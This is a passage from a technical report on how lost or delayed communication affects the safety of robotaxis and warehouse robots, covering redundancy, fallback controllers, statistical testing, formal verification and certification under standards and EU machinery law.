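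Waymo introduced the confirmation requests when its fleet was smaller, and it reports that they worked in smaller outages. A tester would have had to simulate the whole fleet and its remote staff to find this problem, because a test with one car at a dark traffic light would have found nothing wrong. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which should mean fewer requests. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that operators also need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

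### Wuhan: stopping in traffic

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of the Chinese company Baidu's driverless taxis came to a halt in Wuhan. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road without traffic lights, and passengers were afraid to get out because cars were passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Police reported no injuries. But Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of vehicles that had rear-ended stationary taxis, and a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

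The police gave a "system malfunction" as the preliminary cause, and no more specific official explanation seems to have followed. In July, CNN Portugal's *Deixaram passageiros retidos após imobilização repentina* (2026) reported that China was issuing robotaxi licences again after an industry-wide safety review, but gave the cause only as a "system error". Baidu resumed service in parts of Wuhan in August. The city had promised an official report, but Baidu had still not published the cause in early September, according to the Chinese news site FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

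There are signs of a communication fault, but no proof. A recorded message in one taxi gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's backend system was more likely than a failure of the driving software. The analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) considered both a cloud communication problem and a flaw in the algorithms possible. 凤凰网科技's column *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that lost contact with the cloud triggered an automatic stop, but names no source.

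Whatever the cause, stopping in the lane was a poor fallback. Zhu thinks the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. The column also reports that a draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, requires automated vehicles to handle unstable communication or failed remote assistance with their on-board systems. To meet this requirement, a car needs enough sensors and computing power to drive on for a short distance, and this fallback is more complex and harder to verify than braking to a stop.

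### A better fallback for the warehouse

The warehouse has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its only access point fails, all the robots lose their data at once. If they all stop, some may block a crossing or an emergency exit when people need to get out.

It would be better for each robot to slow to 0.5 m/s and clear the crossing using the last picture. If that picture shows 3 m of free space, the robot can travel almost 2.9 m before it has to brake for a rack. But a person may have stepped into that space since. Braking from 0.5 m/s takes half a second, during which the robot moves 12.5 cm and a person walking towards it moves 75 cm. A sensor on the robot that reliably detects people 1 m ahead would therefore be enough, provided it reacts within about 60 ms and does not depend on the Wi-Fi.

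## Redundant links, sensors and models

Redundancy means having a second way to do something in case the first fails. An on-board sensor that keeps working when the Wi-Fi fails is one example. A designer can also add a second data link, or a small controller on the robot that takes over when the robot loses contact with a remote one. These backups help only if the fault that disables the original doesn't disable them too.

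### Two links and their shared outages

Suppose the warehouse has two links, each of which is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, which is 53 minutes a year. Common-cause failures, such as a power cut that disables both links, make this figure too optimistic. If $u$ is the share of time each link is down, and $\beta$ is the share of that downtime with a common cause, both links are down for

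$$U = \beta u + \big((1-\beta)\,u\big)^2$$

With $u = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this gives 0.11%, or about nine and a half hours a year. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so a third link with the same shared causes would reduce this by only about 40 minutes a year, while eliminating half of the shared causes would reduce it by more than four hours.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. Two Wi-Fi bands in one access point depend on the same power supply, cable and software. Two mobile operators may have their antennas on the same mast or use the same fibre to reach it. *DSM-MoC as Baseline* (2022) proposes giving each connected car several operators as a safety measure, but notes that switching networks adds complications.

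A tester can look for shared causes by logging both links at the same time. If two links are each down for ten hours in 1,000 and their failures are independent, they should be down together for about six minutes. If they are down together for an hour, they almost certainly share a cause. The log may not include a power cut, so the tester should also list everything that both links depend on, switch off each item in turn and check whether either link still delivers data. Testers can't switch off public masts, so for mobile networks they have to ask the operators which masts and cables the networks share.

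Sending every message twice over one link is cheaper than adding a second link but helps less. *AgentComm-Bench* (Bansal and Gangwani, 2026) tested repeated messages on simulated robots that received their destinations by radio as they moved around a grid. With 80% of messages lost independently, a second copy reduced the loss to 64%, and the robots reached 21.9% of their destinations instead of 10.0%. On the warehouse link with 10% loss in bursts, a copy sent 50 ms after the original would still leave 8% of messages undelivered, because a burst that blocks the original usually blocks the copy too. Two independent links with the same loss rate would leave 1% undelivered.

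### A sensor on the robot

A second link doesn't help if the ceiling camera sends wrong data, but a sensor on the robot does. The robot's lidar can't fully replace the camera, because only the camera covers the space behind the racks. A robot that has lost the link should therefore slow down at the end of every aisle, even if its lidar is working.

A sensor that freezes or falls behind while seeming to work is more dangerous than one that is unplugged, so unplugging each sensor in turn is not a sufficient test. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that software for combining sensors often assumes that sensors fail independently. This assumption works reasonably well when sunlight blinds a camera and the radar keeps measuring, but it can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the sensors are combined, which can happen even without a radio link.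 *AsyncBEV* (2026) tested two detectors that combine camera images with lidar, and their accuracy fell dramatically when the camera and lidar data were half a second out of step.

A disagreement between two sensors shows that one is wrong but not which one. If the robot can safely stop, the simplest rule is to brake when either sensor reports an obstacle. The robot then misses a person only if both sensors do, but it brakes for every false alarm from either one. The tester has to measure both the missed people and the false alarms. The formula for shared outages also applies to missed people.

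### Two networks that make the same mistakes

Two wires that run along different walls rarely break at the same moment, but two neural networks trained on similar data tend to fail on the same inputs, even if separate teams trained them. The theory behind this dates from the 1980s, when researchers found that separately written programs failed together more often than expected by chance. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) summarizes the explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

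Let $\theta$ be the probability that a newly trained network gets a particular input wrong. It is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that two separately trained networks both fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the result for independent failures. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of warehouse scenes are hard, for instance because a person is crouching beside a pallet, and each network misjudges half of those and none of the rest. Each network then fails in 0.5% of scenes, and both fail in 0.25%. Adding the second network halves the failures, whereas an independent one would reduce them by a factor of 200.

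*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) examined whether redundant networks could reduce the enormous amount of test driving that a self-driving car needs. They could if their errors were almost uncorrelated, but the errors of simple networks that processed the same sensor's data were too correlated. According to the paper, this finding doesn't carry over directly to sensors as different as camera and lidar.

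*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured how much a majority vote helps among several versions of a program written by language models. The vote achieved less than half of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. Mixing models, programming languages or prompts helped, but the most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, while the better of the two scored 0.98 alone. The numbers don't transfer to robot controllers, but the cause, correlated failures, is probably similar.

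According to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), experiments show that diversity can still reduce the probability of failure by an average of one or two orders of magnitude. With that improvement, two components that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in 10,000 to 100,000 uses, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. A tester can estimate the benefit for a particular pair of networks by running both on the same scenes and counting joint failures.

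A shared component can remove the benefit of redundancy entirely. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* describes two checks of a satellite catalogue that used the same table of status codes, so they could never disagree about a code. Two planners that share a bad link have much the same problem, because both receive the same outdated positions.

### Late data from other vehicles

In cooperative perception, vehicles share what their sensors detect, so that a car can react to a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. The shared data gives the car a second source of information, but it arrives by radio and can make the receiving car's perception worse. A car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 m in 400 ms, more than its own length. A report delayed that long gives a position the car has already left, and the receiving car may register two cars instead of one.

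*EgoRefine* (Kong, Zang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten sharing methods against a car's own sensors alone on V2V4Real, a set of recordings from two real cars. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with missed and false detections. A detection counts only if the predicted and real boxes overlap by at least 70% of the area they cover together.

| Method | No delay | 100 ms | 200 ms | 400 ms |
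|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own sensors only | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| AttFuse | 33.3 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.1 |
| CoBEVT | 38.8 | 32.1 | 30.4 | 29.3 |
| TraF-Align | 44.1 | 40.0 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| EgoRefine | 47.5 | 43.2 | 42.9 | 41.8 |

Four of the ten methods performed worse than the car's own sensors at a delay of 100 ms, and eight did at 300 ms. The other two, TraF-Align and EgoRefine, predict how objects have moved during the delay. EgoRefine was trained and tested only on delays of up to 400 ms, so its behaviour at longer delays is unknown. The harm from delay also depends on how much precision the car needs. With a required overlap of only 50%, all ten methods still beat the car's own sensors at 400 ms.

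Missing data seems to do less damage than late data, probably because the car falls back on what it can detect itself. One method in *Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) scored only 0.6 points lower when 30% of its packets were lost. Yazgan, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2026) tested both faults together in *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*. On a scale from 0 to 1, their method scored 0.664 with perfect communication, 0.635 with irregular delays averaging 500 ms, and 0.621 when bursts of loss also removed whole regions of the shared data. They describe the losses as a stress test, not a calibrated model of a radio channel. They compare these results with another sharing method but not with a car using only its own sensors, so the small decline doesn't prove that sharing was still worthwhile.

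A real radio link performs much worse than most benchmarks assume. In *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026), three cars and a roadside unit exchanged data over C-V2X, a radio standard for vehicles. One method, V2VNet, sends 10 MB per partner for every set of measurements, which would take 107 seconds to transmit with three partners. It scored 0.32, while single cars with simpler detectors scored 0.34 to 0.38. V2VNet had scored 0.43 with the roadside unit as its only partner, but additional partners congested the channel and lowered its score. CoSDH, which sends only about 0.06 MB per partner, scored 0.75, close to the 0.81 it reached with an unlimited link.

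Position errors can also create ghost vehicles. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve*, simulated a motorway on which a car's own sensors correctly located 71% of nearby vehicles, because other traffic blocked the rest. Shared data raised this to about 98% under ideal conditions. Satellite positioning errors of around 2 m added, on average, one nonexistent vehicle in every 50 m band of distance. The simulation had no delay, but an uncorrected delay of about 144 ms would also misplace a car travelling at 50 km/h by 2 m.

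These results measure detection, and a detection error doesn't always cause an accident. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) tested driving in closed-loop simulation, with data from roadside units delayed by 500 to 1,000 ms. With the sharing method V2X-ViT, the delay lowered the car's driving score from 81.0 to 65.1, below the 69.1 of a car using only its own sensors. The collision rate rose from 26.3% to 42.1%, compared with 36.8% for the car on its own. These percentages correspond to 19 routes, so the difference between 42.1% and 36.8% is a single collision. Despite the delay, the other three sharing methods had higher driving scores than the car on its own. The experiment shows that delay can remove the benefit of sharing, but it is too small to show that sharing then causes more collisions than it prevents.

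A tester should include the car's own sensors in every comparison and find the data age at which sharing stops helping, so that the car can discard anything older. It is also sensible to let shared data add obstacles but never remove one that the car's own sensors detect, because a false obstacle usually causes unnecessary braking, while removing a real pedestrian may cause a death.

### A small model on the robot

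CloudEdgeVLA, the system in *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, runs small networks on the robot that use a task summary from a large remote model. The small networks tolerate late summaries well, but they can't replace the large model because they have no task without a summary. They also have no input for the summary's age, so during a long outage they would keep using the last one, perhaps trying to pick up an object that someone had removed.

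A real second controller needs its own instructions and must be able to finish the job, or at least park the robot safely. Suppose the warehouse robot has a large planner running on a server and a small one on board. The first test is to run complete deliveries with the link switched off, which shows what the small planner can do alone and how fast it may drive. If the developers trained it to imitate the large planner, it probably makes some of the same mistakes.

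### Switching over and back

Two controllers that are each safe alone can still cause a collision when one takes over from the other. Suppose the remote planner is passing a pallet on the left, and the small planner would pass it on the right. If the link fails 1 m before the pallet, the robot may swerve into it. A 20-second manoeuvre at 20 updates a second has 400 possible switching moments, and a simulator can test a switch at each one.

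The small planner also needs recent data to start from. If it uses the last four sets of positions or a recurrent memory, it should run continuously in the background, with its commands ignored, so that it doesn't start with an empty memory in the middle of a turn. The switching software also needs a test, because both planners depend on it. A tester can crash it on purpose and check that the robot stops.

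Returning to the remote planner is at least as risky. When the link recovers, the network may first deliver commands queued during the outage, which refer to a place the robot has already left. The tester should delay the link as well as cut it, and check that the robot rejects every command based on a picture from before the outage. If an access point restarts, all the robots will contact the server at once, as the Waymo cars did when they overloaded their remote staff in San Francisco, so one test should reconnect the whole fleet together.

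A link that keeps failing and recovering can make the robot switch constantly between planners. The usual remedy is to wait until the link has worked continuously for a while before switching back. The table shows the effect of this wait on the bursty warehouse link, which loses 10% of messages in bursts averaging five messages, if the robot switches to the small planner after three lost messages in a row.

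| Messages in a row before returning | Switches to the small planner per hour | Time under the remote planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 922 | 94% |
| 20 (one second) | 687 | 70% |
| 100 (five seconds) | 147 | 15% |

Waiting five seconds prevents most of the switching, but the robot then spends 85% of its time under the small planner's control. On such a link, the small planner is effectively the main controller, so it needs at least as much testing as the large one.

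## How much testing and proof can show

A test campaign gives a share of failed runs, while a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour. To get from one to the other, a tester multiplies how often each channel condition occurs by the probability that it leads to a hazard, and adds up the results:

$$\lambda = \sum_c f_c\,p_c$$

where $f_c$ is the number of times an hour that condition $c$ occurs and $p_c$ is the probability of a hazard each time. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the failure probability of a learned model in the same way, so a wrong answer counts in proportion to how often its input occurs.

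The table applies this to the bursty warehouse link. The hazard probabilities are invented.

| Messages lost in a row | Gaps per hour | Hazard probability per gap | Hazards per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 703 | $10^{-10}$ | $0.07 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 4 to 9 | 544 | $10^{-9}$ | $0.54 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 10 or more | 193 | $10^{-8}$ | $1.93 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The total is about $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ hazards an hour, two and a half times the SIL 2 limit. The longest gaps make up 13% of all gaps but cause three quarters of the hazards. A tester who ran each kind of gap equally often and used the plain average would get twice the true rate.

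### The rule of three

Probabilities this small are hard to establish by testing. If the hazard probability is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no hazard in $N$ runs is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If each test run independently has probability $p$ of producing a hazard, the chance of seeing no hazard in $N$ runs falls to 5% when $pN$ is about 3. After $N$ runs without a hazard, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $3/N$. This is known as the rule of three.

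The rule applies only if the runs are independent, so replaying the same ten recorded outages 1,000 times does not count as 10,000 runs. The runs must also contain easy and difficult situations in the same proportions as real use. The controller must stay the same, so retraining it restarts the count. A failed run still counts even after someone fixes the bug that caused it. With one hazard in $N$ runs, the limit rises to about $4.7/N$.

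The warehouse link produces 737 gaps of four or more messages an hour. Even if nothing else ever caused a hazard, the SIL 2 limit would require

$$p < \frac{10^{-6}}{737} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-9}, \qquad N > \frac{3}{1.4 \times 10^{-9}} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{9}$$

or more than two billion simulated gaps without a hazard. The desktop computer in the ComFASE experiments managed 11,250 runs in seven hours, and at that speed two billion would take 157 years. With 500 such computers it would take about four months, which is possible, but the developers would have to repeat it after every retraining. A single real robot would need three million hours, or 342 years.

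This is why designers rely on a verified fallback, as in the Simplex architecture. Suppose an independent stopping function prevents all but one in 10,000 of the collisions that the planner would otherwise cause. The planner's own hazard probability can then be 10,000 times higher, and demonstrating that takes about 220,000 runs without a hazard, or less than six days on the desktop computer. The figure of one in 10,000 also needs evidence, but the stopping function is simple enough to analyse and does not change when somebody retrains the planner. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the planner and the stopping function fail independently.

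In Pai's example, the error rate allowed for a neural network depends on whether its misses are independent. A system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect no-entry signs, and its probability of missing a sign must be at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$. It takes 12 images of each sign and must detect the sign in at least six. If the misses are independent, the network can miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images. Pai sets the limit at 10% and calculates that 26,393 independent, representative samples are enough to measure the error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with at most a 0.1% chance of a larger deviation.

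But if a frozen image caused the network to miss either all 12 images or none, a 10% miss rate per image would mean a 10% miss rate per sign, 500 times the target. Pai explicitly assumes no transmission errors. On a bad link, a tester would have to count missed signs rather than missed images, and would need far more data.

### Getting more out of each run

Most simulated gaps are uninformative because nobody is near the robot. If warehouse logs show a person nearby in one gap out of 1,000, the tester can simulate only those gaps and multiply the resulting hazard probability by 0.001. This reduces the 2.2 billion runs to 2.2 million, but the result then depends on the logs being accurate. If a person is actually nearby in one gap out of 100, the hazard rate is ten times higher than calculated.

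Importance sampling extends this idea. The tester draws dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and gives each resulting hazard a smaller weight. If condition $x$ has probability $P(x)$ in reality and $Q(x)$ in the test, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a hazard and 0 otherwise. On the warehouse link, only one burst in 6,000 lasts two seconds (40 messages) or more. If the tester lowers the recovery probability from 0.2 to 0.025, more than a third of the bursts last that long. A collision in a burst of exactly 40 messages then counts as only 0.0036 of a collision.

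The method can fail without warning. If the robot is most vulnerable to two single losses at particular moments, a test full of long bursts will rarely include that pattern, and the estimate will be much too low. A guided search beforehand can reveal such patterns.

Testing an old planner and its retrained version on the same random sequences, called a paired design, reduces the number of runs needed to tell whether the new one is better. Suppose the old planner collides in 50 of 1,000 runs and the new one in 40. If each planner is tested on its own random sequences, the standard error of the difference is 0.93 percentage points, so the one-point improvement could easily be chance. If both are tested on the same 1,000 sequences, and the new planner avoids 12 of the old one's collisions but causes two others, the standard error is only 0.37 points. An unpaired test would need about six times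 as many runs for the same precision. Liu and Thapa Magar used a paired design in their tests of camera rotation and delay.

Faults that are harmless alone can be dangerous together, so a tester also needs to cover combinations. Ten faults that are each present or absent have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen ones are enough to test every pair of faults with both present, each present without the other, and both absent. These six can reveal dangerous pairs but can miss a hazard that requires three faults, and each still needs many runs.

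### Errors that more runs do not remove

More runs reduce the random error in an estimate, but not the error caused by inaccuracies in the simulator. If the simulated cameras always detect a person crouching beside a pallet, even a billion runs will include no missed detections of that person.

A wrong channel model causes a similar problem. Suppose the real link loses 10% of its messages, as in the model, but its loss bursts average ten messages instead of five. Gaps of four or more lost messages become rarer, at 525 an hour instead of 737. Outages of two seconds or more become 49 times as frequent, at about 12 an hour instead of one every four hours. A tester who checked only the loss rate and the number of gaps might conclude that the model was too pessimistic.

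Driving a real robot cannot replace the simulation. A week of non-stop driving on the bursty link produces about 124,000 long gaps. If none of them causes a hazard, the rule of three gives an upper limit of $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$ per gap, about 18,000 times too high. But a week is plenty of time to check the simulator by comparing measured burst lengths, braking distances and planned paths with the simulated ones. If several channel models remain plausible after these measurements, the tester should calculate the hazard rate for each and use the highest.

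### A loss threshold for linear systems

For simple systems, mathematics can replace the runs. In a linear system with one variable, the state changes by a constant factor $a$ between messages, plus some random noise:

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + w_k$$

If $a$ is greater than 1, deviations grow by themselves, as when a pole tips over. An estimator calculates the state from whatever messages arrive. When a message goes missing, the variance of the estimation error (its average square) grows by the factor $a^2$, plus the variance of the noise. When a message arrives, the variance falls back to a limited value. If each message arrives independently with probability $\gamma$, the average growth factor per step is $(1-\gamma)\,a^2$, and the average stays bounded if this is below 1:

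$$\gamma > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}$$

Sinopoli and colleagues proved this in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004). For $a = 1.2$, the threshold arrival probability is $1 - 1/1.44 \approx 0.31$, so the system can lose up to 69% of its messages. A rack's position has $a = 1$ because an error in it does not multiply, so any arrival probability above zero is enough.

A bounded average is not the same as safety. After ten losses in a row, an initial error is $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$ times as large, and one such error may be enough for the pole to fall. The threshold also depends on independent losses. If they come in bursts that end with probability $r$ after each message, the average growth factor within a burst is $(1-r)\,a^2$, and the condition becomes

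$$r > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}$$

The warehouse link has $r = 0.2$, below the required 0.31. The average squared error would therefore grow without limit, even though 90% of the messages arrive.

The proof gives no such threshold for a neural controller, because it relies on the single number $a$ to describe the effect of every loss, whereas a network's reaction depends on the situation. A position error of 20 cm may not change the path at all on open floor, but an error of 1 cm may reverse the steering when the network is about to switch from passing a pallet on the left to passing it on the right. A conventional estimator in front of the network can limit the error in the positions, but it does not limit how the network responds to them.

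### Reachability analysis

A proof for a neural controller has to examine whole sets of situations. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the usual method, called reachability analysis. For the warehouse robot, it would work as follows:

1. The tool starts with every state the robot could be in, for example 2.9 to 3.1 m from a rack at 1.9 to 2.1 m/s.
2. It calculates a range that contains every command the network could issue in any of these states.
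3. It calculates a set that contains every state the robot could reach in one control step with any of these commands.
4. It uses this set as the new starting point and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the end of the chosen period.

If none of these sets includes a collision, no run from any of the starting states can end in one during that period. Simulation can't show this because it tries only some of the starting states. For nonlinear systems, no algorithm can calculate the exact sets in general, so the tools calculate larger sets that contain them. A proof of safety based on the larger sets is still valid, but if one of them touches the rack, the robot may or may not be safe.

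The main difficulty is keeping the sets small. Suppose a controller subtracts half of a deviation at every step, and the deviation starts between 0 and 1. After one step it is between 0 and 0.5. A tool that ignores the connection between the deviation and the amount subtracted takes a value between 0 and 0.5 from a value between 0 and 1, and gets a range from -0.5 to 1. After ten steps, the true range is 0.001 wide and the calculated one is 58 wide. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) calls this accumulation of error the wrapping effect. Better tools limit it by expressing later states as formulas in terms of the starting state.

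Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) compared reachability analysis with random testing in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They simulated a rover with a conventional controller and uncertain position data, using 10,000 random runs from each starting state. The runs missed many unsafe starting states that the analysis found. The estimates from random testing had settled after the first tenth of the runs, so a few thousand more would probably not have helped. Both results can be correct, because the analysis assumes the worst possible sequence of errors, which random errors may almost never produce. Reachability analysis is therefore better suited to protecting against an attacker than to estimating a failure rate.

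They also analysed a neural controller for the rover. The rover's position error can grow by up to 10 cm in each direction for every second since it last switched on its headlights. For each state, they calculated how long the rover could safely continue in the dark. This limit resembles the warehouse robot's longest tolerable data age, but it accounts for the network's behaviour. The rover's model has only three variables and fixed obstacles, and the rover drives at a constant 1 m/s.

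The guarantee also depends on the assumed error limits. For a taxiing aircraft that estimates its position from camera images, Lin and colleagues could prove safety only with limits that covered at most 99.68% of the errors in their test data. Errors beyond the limits don't necessarily cause an accident, but the proof doesn't cover them, so any safety claim about them needs a statistical argument.

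### Delay and lost messages in a proof

Delay makes the analysis harder because the tool has to keep track of old data. *Neural Vector Lyapunov-Razumikhin Certificates for Delayed Interconnected Systems* (2026) analyses a history of states, which multiplies the number of variables by the longest delay in steps plus one. With four variables (two for position, plus heading and speed) and a delay of up to four steps, the warehouse robot would need 20 variables. If only the commands are late, the tool can add the recent commands to the current state, as *Cross-Layer Design of Automotive Systems* (2020) does. With two commands per step, the robot would then need 12 variables. Methods that divide each variable into a grid, as Lin and colleagues do, become impractical well before 12 variables, which would give $10^{24}$ grid points at 100 points per variable.

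*Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) also verifies neural controllers under delay, including for machines whose physical parameters are known only to within a range.

At each step, the robot either gets a new command or, if the message is lost, continues with the old one. A tool can follow both outcomes, but without a limit on losses, the possibilities include one where no message ever arrives again and the robot hits the rack. A proof therefore needs a limit such as "at most $m$ misses in any $K$ consecutive messages", which engineers call weakly hard. If at most three of any 20 consecutive messages can be lost, only 1,351 of the roughly one million possible loss patterns for 20 messages remain.

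*Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems* (2020) also defines limits that restrict only the number of consecutive losses. Such a limit can allow a high loss rate. For example, a rule against losing four messages in a row still allows three losses after every message received, a loss rate of 75%.

The proof must also match what the robot does after a loss. *SAW* (2020), a tool that checks whether a system is safe under a given limit on missed deadlines, assumes that the control input is zero after a miss. Its result would therefore not apply to a robot that repeats its last command. If the command is an acceleration, a zero input keeps the robot rolling at the same speed. Late data also needs separate treatment. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) points out that some earlier results for lost packets do not extend to computations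 that finish late.

No ordinary radio link can guarantee a limit on consecutive losses. The bursty warehouse link exceeds a limit of three 737 times an hour. A practical approach would be to prove that the planner is safe for up to three losses in a row and have a monitor trigger the fallback at the fourth. The proof must also show that the robot can stop from every state it could have reached by then.

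Another option is to design the controller so that losses matter less. In *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026), every message contains a sequence of future commands, which the machine stores in a buffer and carries out if later messages go missing. The sequence has to outlast nearly all gaps. Suppose the warehouse planner ran on a server and sent its commands over Wi-Fi with 10% loss. For longer gaps to occur less than once in a million hours, each message would need 11 future commands if losses were independent, but 96, or almost five seconds of driving, if losses came in bursts averaging five messages. People move too much in five seconds for the machine to drive safely on old commands, so it would be better to end every sequence with braking to a standstill.

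### The largest systems verified so far

An annual competition shows what the tools can handle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. No network had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The table shows four of the problems.

| Problem | State variables | Simulated period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
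| Drone reaches and holds a height | 12 | 5 s | Two tools succeeded, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Robot drives around an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | Two tools succeeded with the ordinary network, all four with one trained for robustness |
| Cart balances a pole | 4 | 10 s | One tool succeeded, for a smaller range of starting states |
| Spacecraft docks | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved for the full range of starting states |

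Difficulty depends on more than the number of variables. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the cart is hard because its controller acts 50 times a second, which gives the excess in the calculated sets more steps to build up. They attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the spacecraft's distance from its target.

The robot problem is the closest to the warehouse, but it is still much easier, with a single fixed obstacle and a robot that starts from rest within a 20 cm square. One tool, CORA, needed 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network but only 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained for robustness on whole sets of inputs instead of single examples. Developers who want a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

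The limits are moving slowly. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 problems as the 2026 competition, and the verdicts hardly changed between the two years, although one tool became much faster on several problems. Wang and colleagues had already tested systems with up to 12 variables in 2023. The competition may not include the largest system anyone has verified, but it is a reasonable guide to what general-purpose tools can do.

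None of the 12 problems includes lost messages, but one shows that timing can change whether a controller passes. In the single-pendulum problem, the network issues a command every 50 ms, and three tools proved that the pendulum meets its target. The fourth tool, immrax, models the same network as reacting continuously, and it found a run that misses the target. Because the network failed with the faster reaction, a proof for a slower link can't be assumed to hold for a perfect one, or the reverse.

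The drone's network has about 9,000 weights, while VLA models have billions. These tools may be able to verify a small planner that receives a short list of obstacle positions, at least for a few seconds of driving past fixed obstacles. For a robot controlled by a VLA model, the realistic candidate for a proof is the conventional function that stops the robot.

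## Certification: standards, law and the safety case

Before anyone may use the warehouse robot, its manufacturer has to convince people who did not build it that it is safe. An assessor checks the calculations, tests and proofs against technical standards. The law determines which machines need an outside assessment. Most standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who does not follow them has to show in some other way that the machine is safe.

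### Five documents and the gap between them

No single standard covers a learned controller that depends on a radio link. These five documents come closest:

| Document | Subject | Communication | Learned components | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Faults in safety systems, all industries | Requires an estimate of undetected errors | The 2010 edition advises against AI for fault correction, and the new draft refers to outside guidance | Final vote on Part 3 of the third edition closes on 13 November |
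| ISO 26262 | Faults in road vehicles | Treats bad messages as one way for a failure to spread | No dedicated requirements | Second edition, from 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault in road vehicles | Can cover a link that works but is too slow | Describes training, without a pass mark | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Builds on the two vehicle standards | Covers development from requirements to operation | Published in December 2024 as a preliminary standard |
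| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions, all industries | Builds on IEC 61508 | Sorts AI into three classes | Non-binding report, with its successor TS 22440 still in draft |

ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera with no faults may be unable to recognise a person crouching beside a pallet.

A bad link can fall under either kind of standard. A crashed access point is a fault, but if 30 robots share the Wi-Fi and every message takes 200 ms, the robots act on old data even though nothing has broken. A wrong answer from a neural network is just as hard to classify. Morikawa and Matsubara note that the approach behind ISO 21448 treats it as a performance limit, while one of their own proposals treats it as a component failure. The choice matters because an assessor will ask for failure rates and fault detection for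 a component failure, but for evidence from many driving situations for a performance limit.

The documents leave a gap at the point where the safety layer passes a message to the AI controller. The communication standards apply only until the safety layer outputs a valid message or a marked substitute value. The AI documents address whether the training data matches the conditions of use, but they don't appear to specify how many consecutive lost messages a controller must tolerate or how to test this, so the manufacturer has to propose a test and defend it to the assessor.

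### The Machinery Regulation

EU law classes the warehouse robot as machinery. According to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive on 20 January 2027, and machines lawfully on the market before then remain legal. The regulation excludes aircraft and most road vehicles, which have their own rules.

The consolidated text on EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), treats the network connection like the power supply. An interruption, the return of the connection, or its "fluctuation in whatever manner" must not lead to a hazardous situation. That wording covers jitter and scattered losses as well as complete outages. Four of the more specific requirements affect the robot directly:

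| Requirement | Consequence in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| The machine must not start unexpectedly | Commands queued during an outage must not set the robot moving |
| An outage must not prevent a stop that someone has already ordered | Once the robot has received a stop command, it must finish braking without the link |
| The machine must not drop what it is holding | The robot must brake gently enough to keep a tall load on board |
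| Protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command | If the stopping function relies on the ceiling camera, it must stop the robot when the data is missing |

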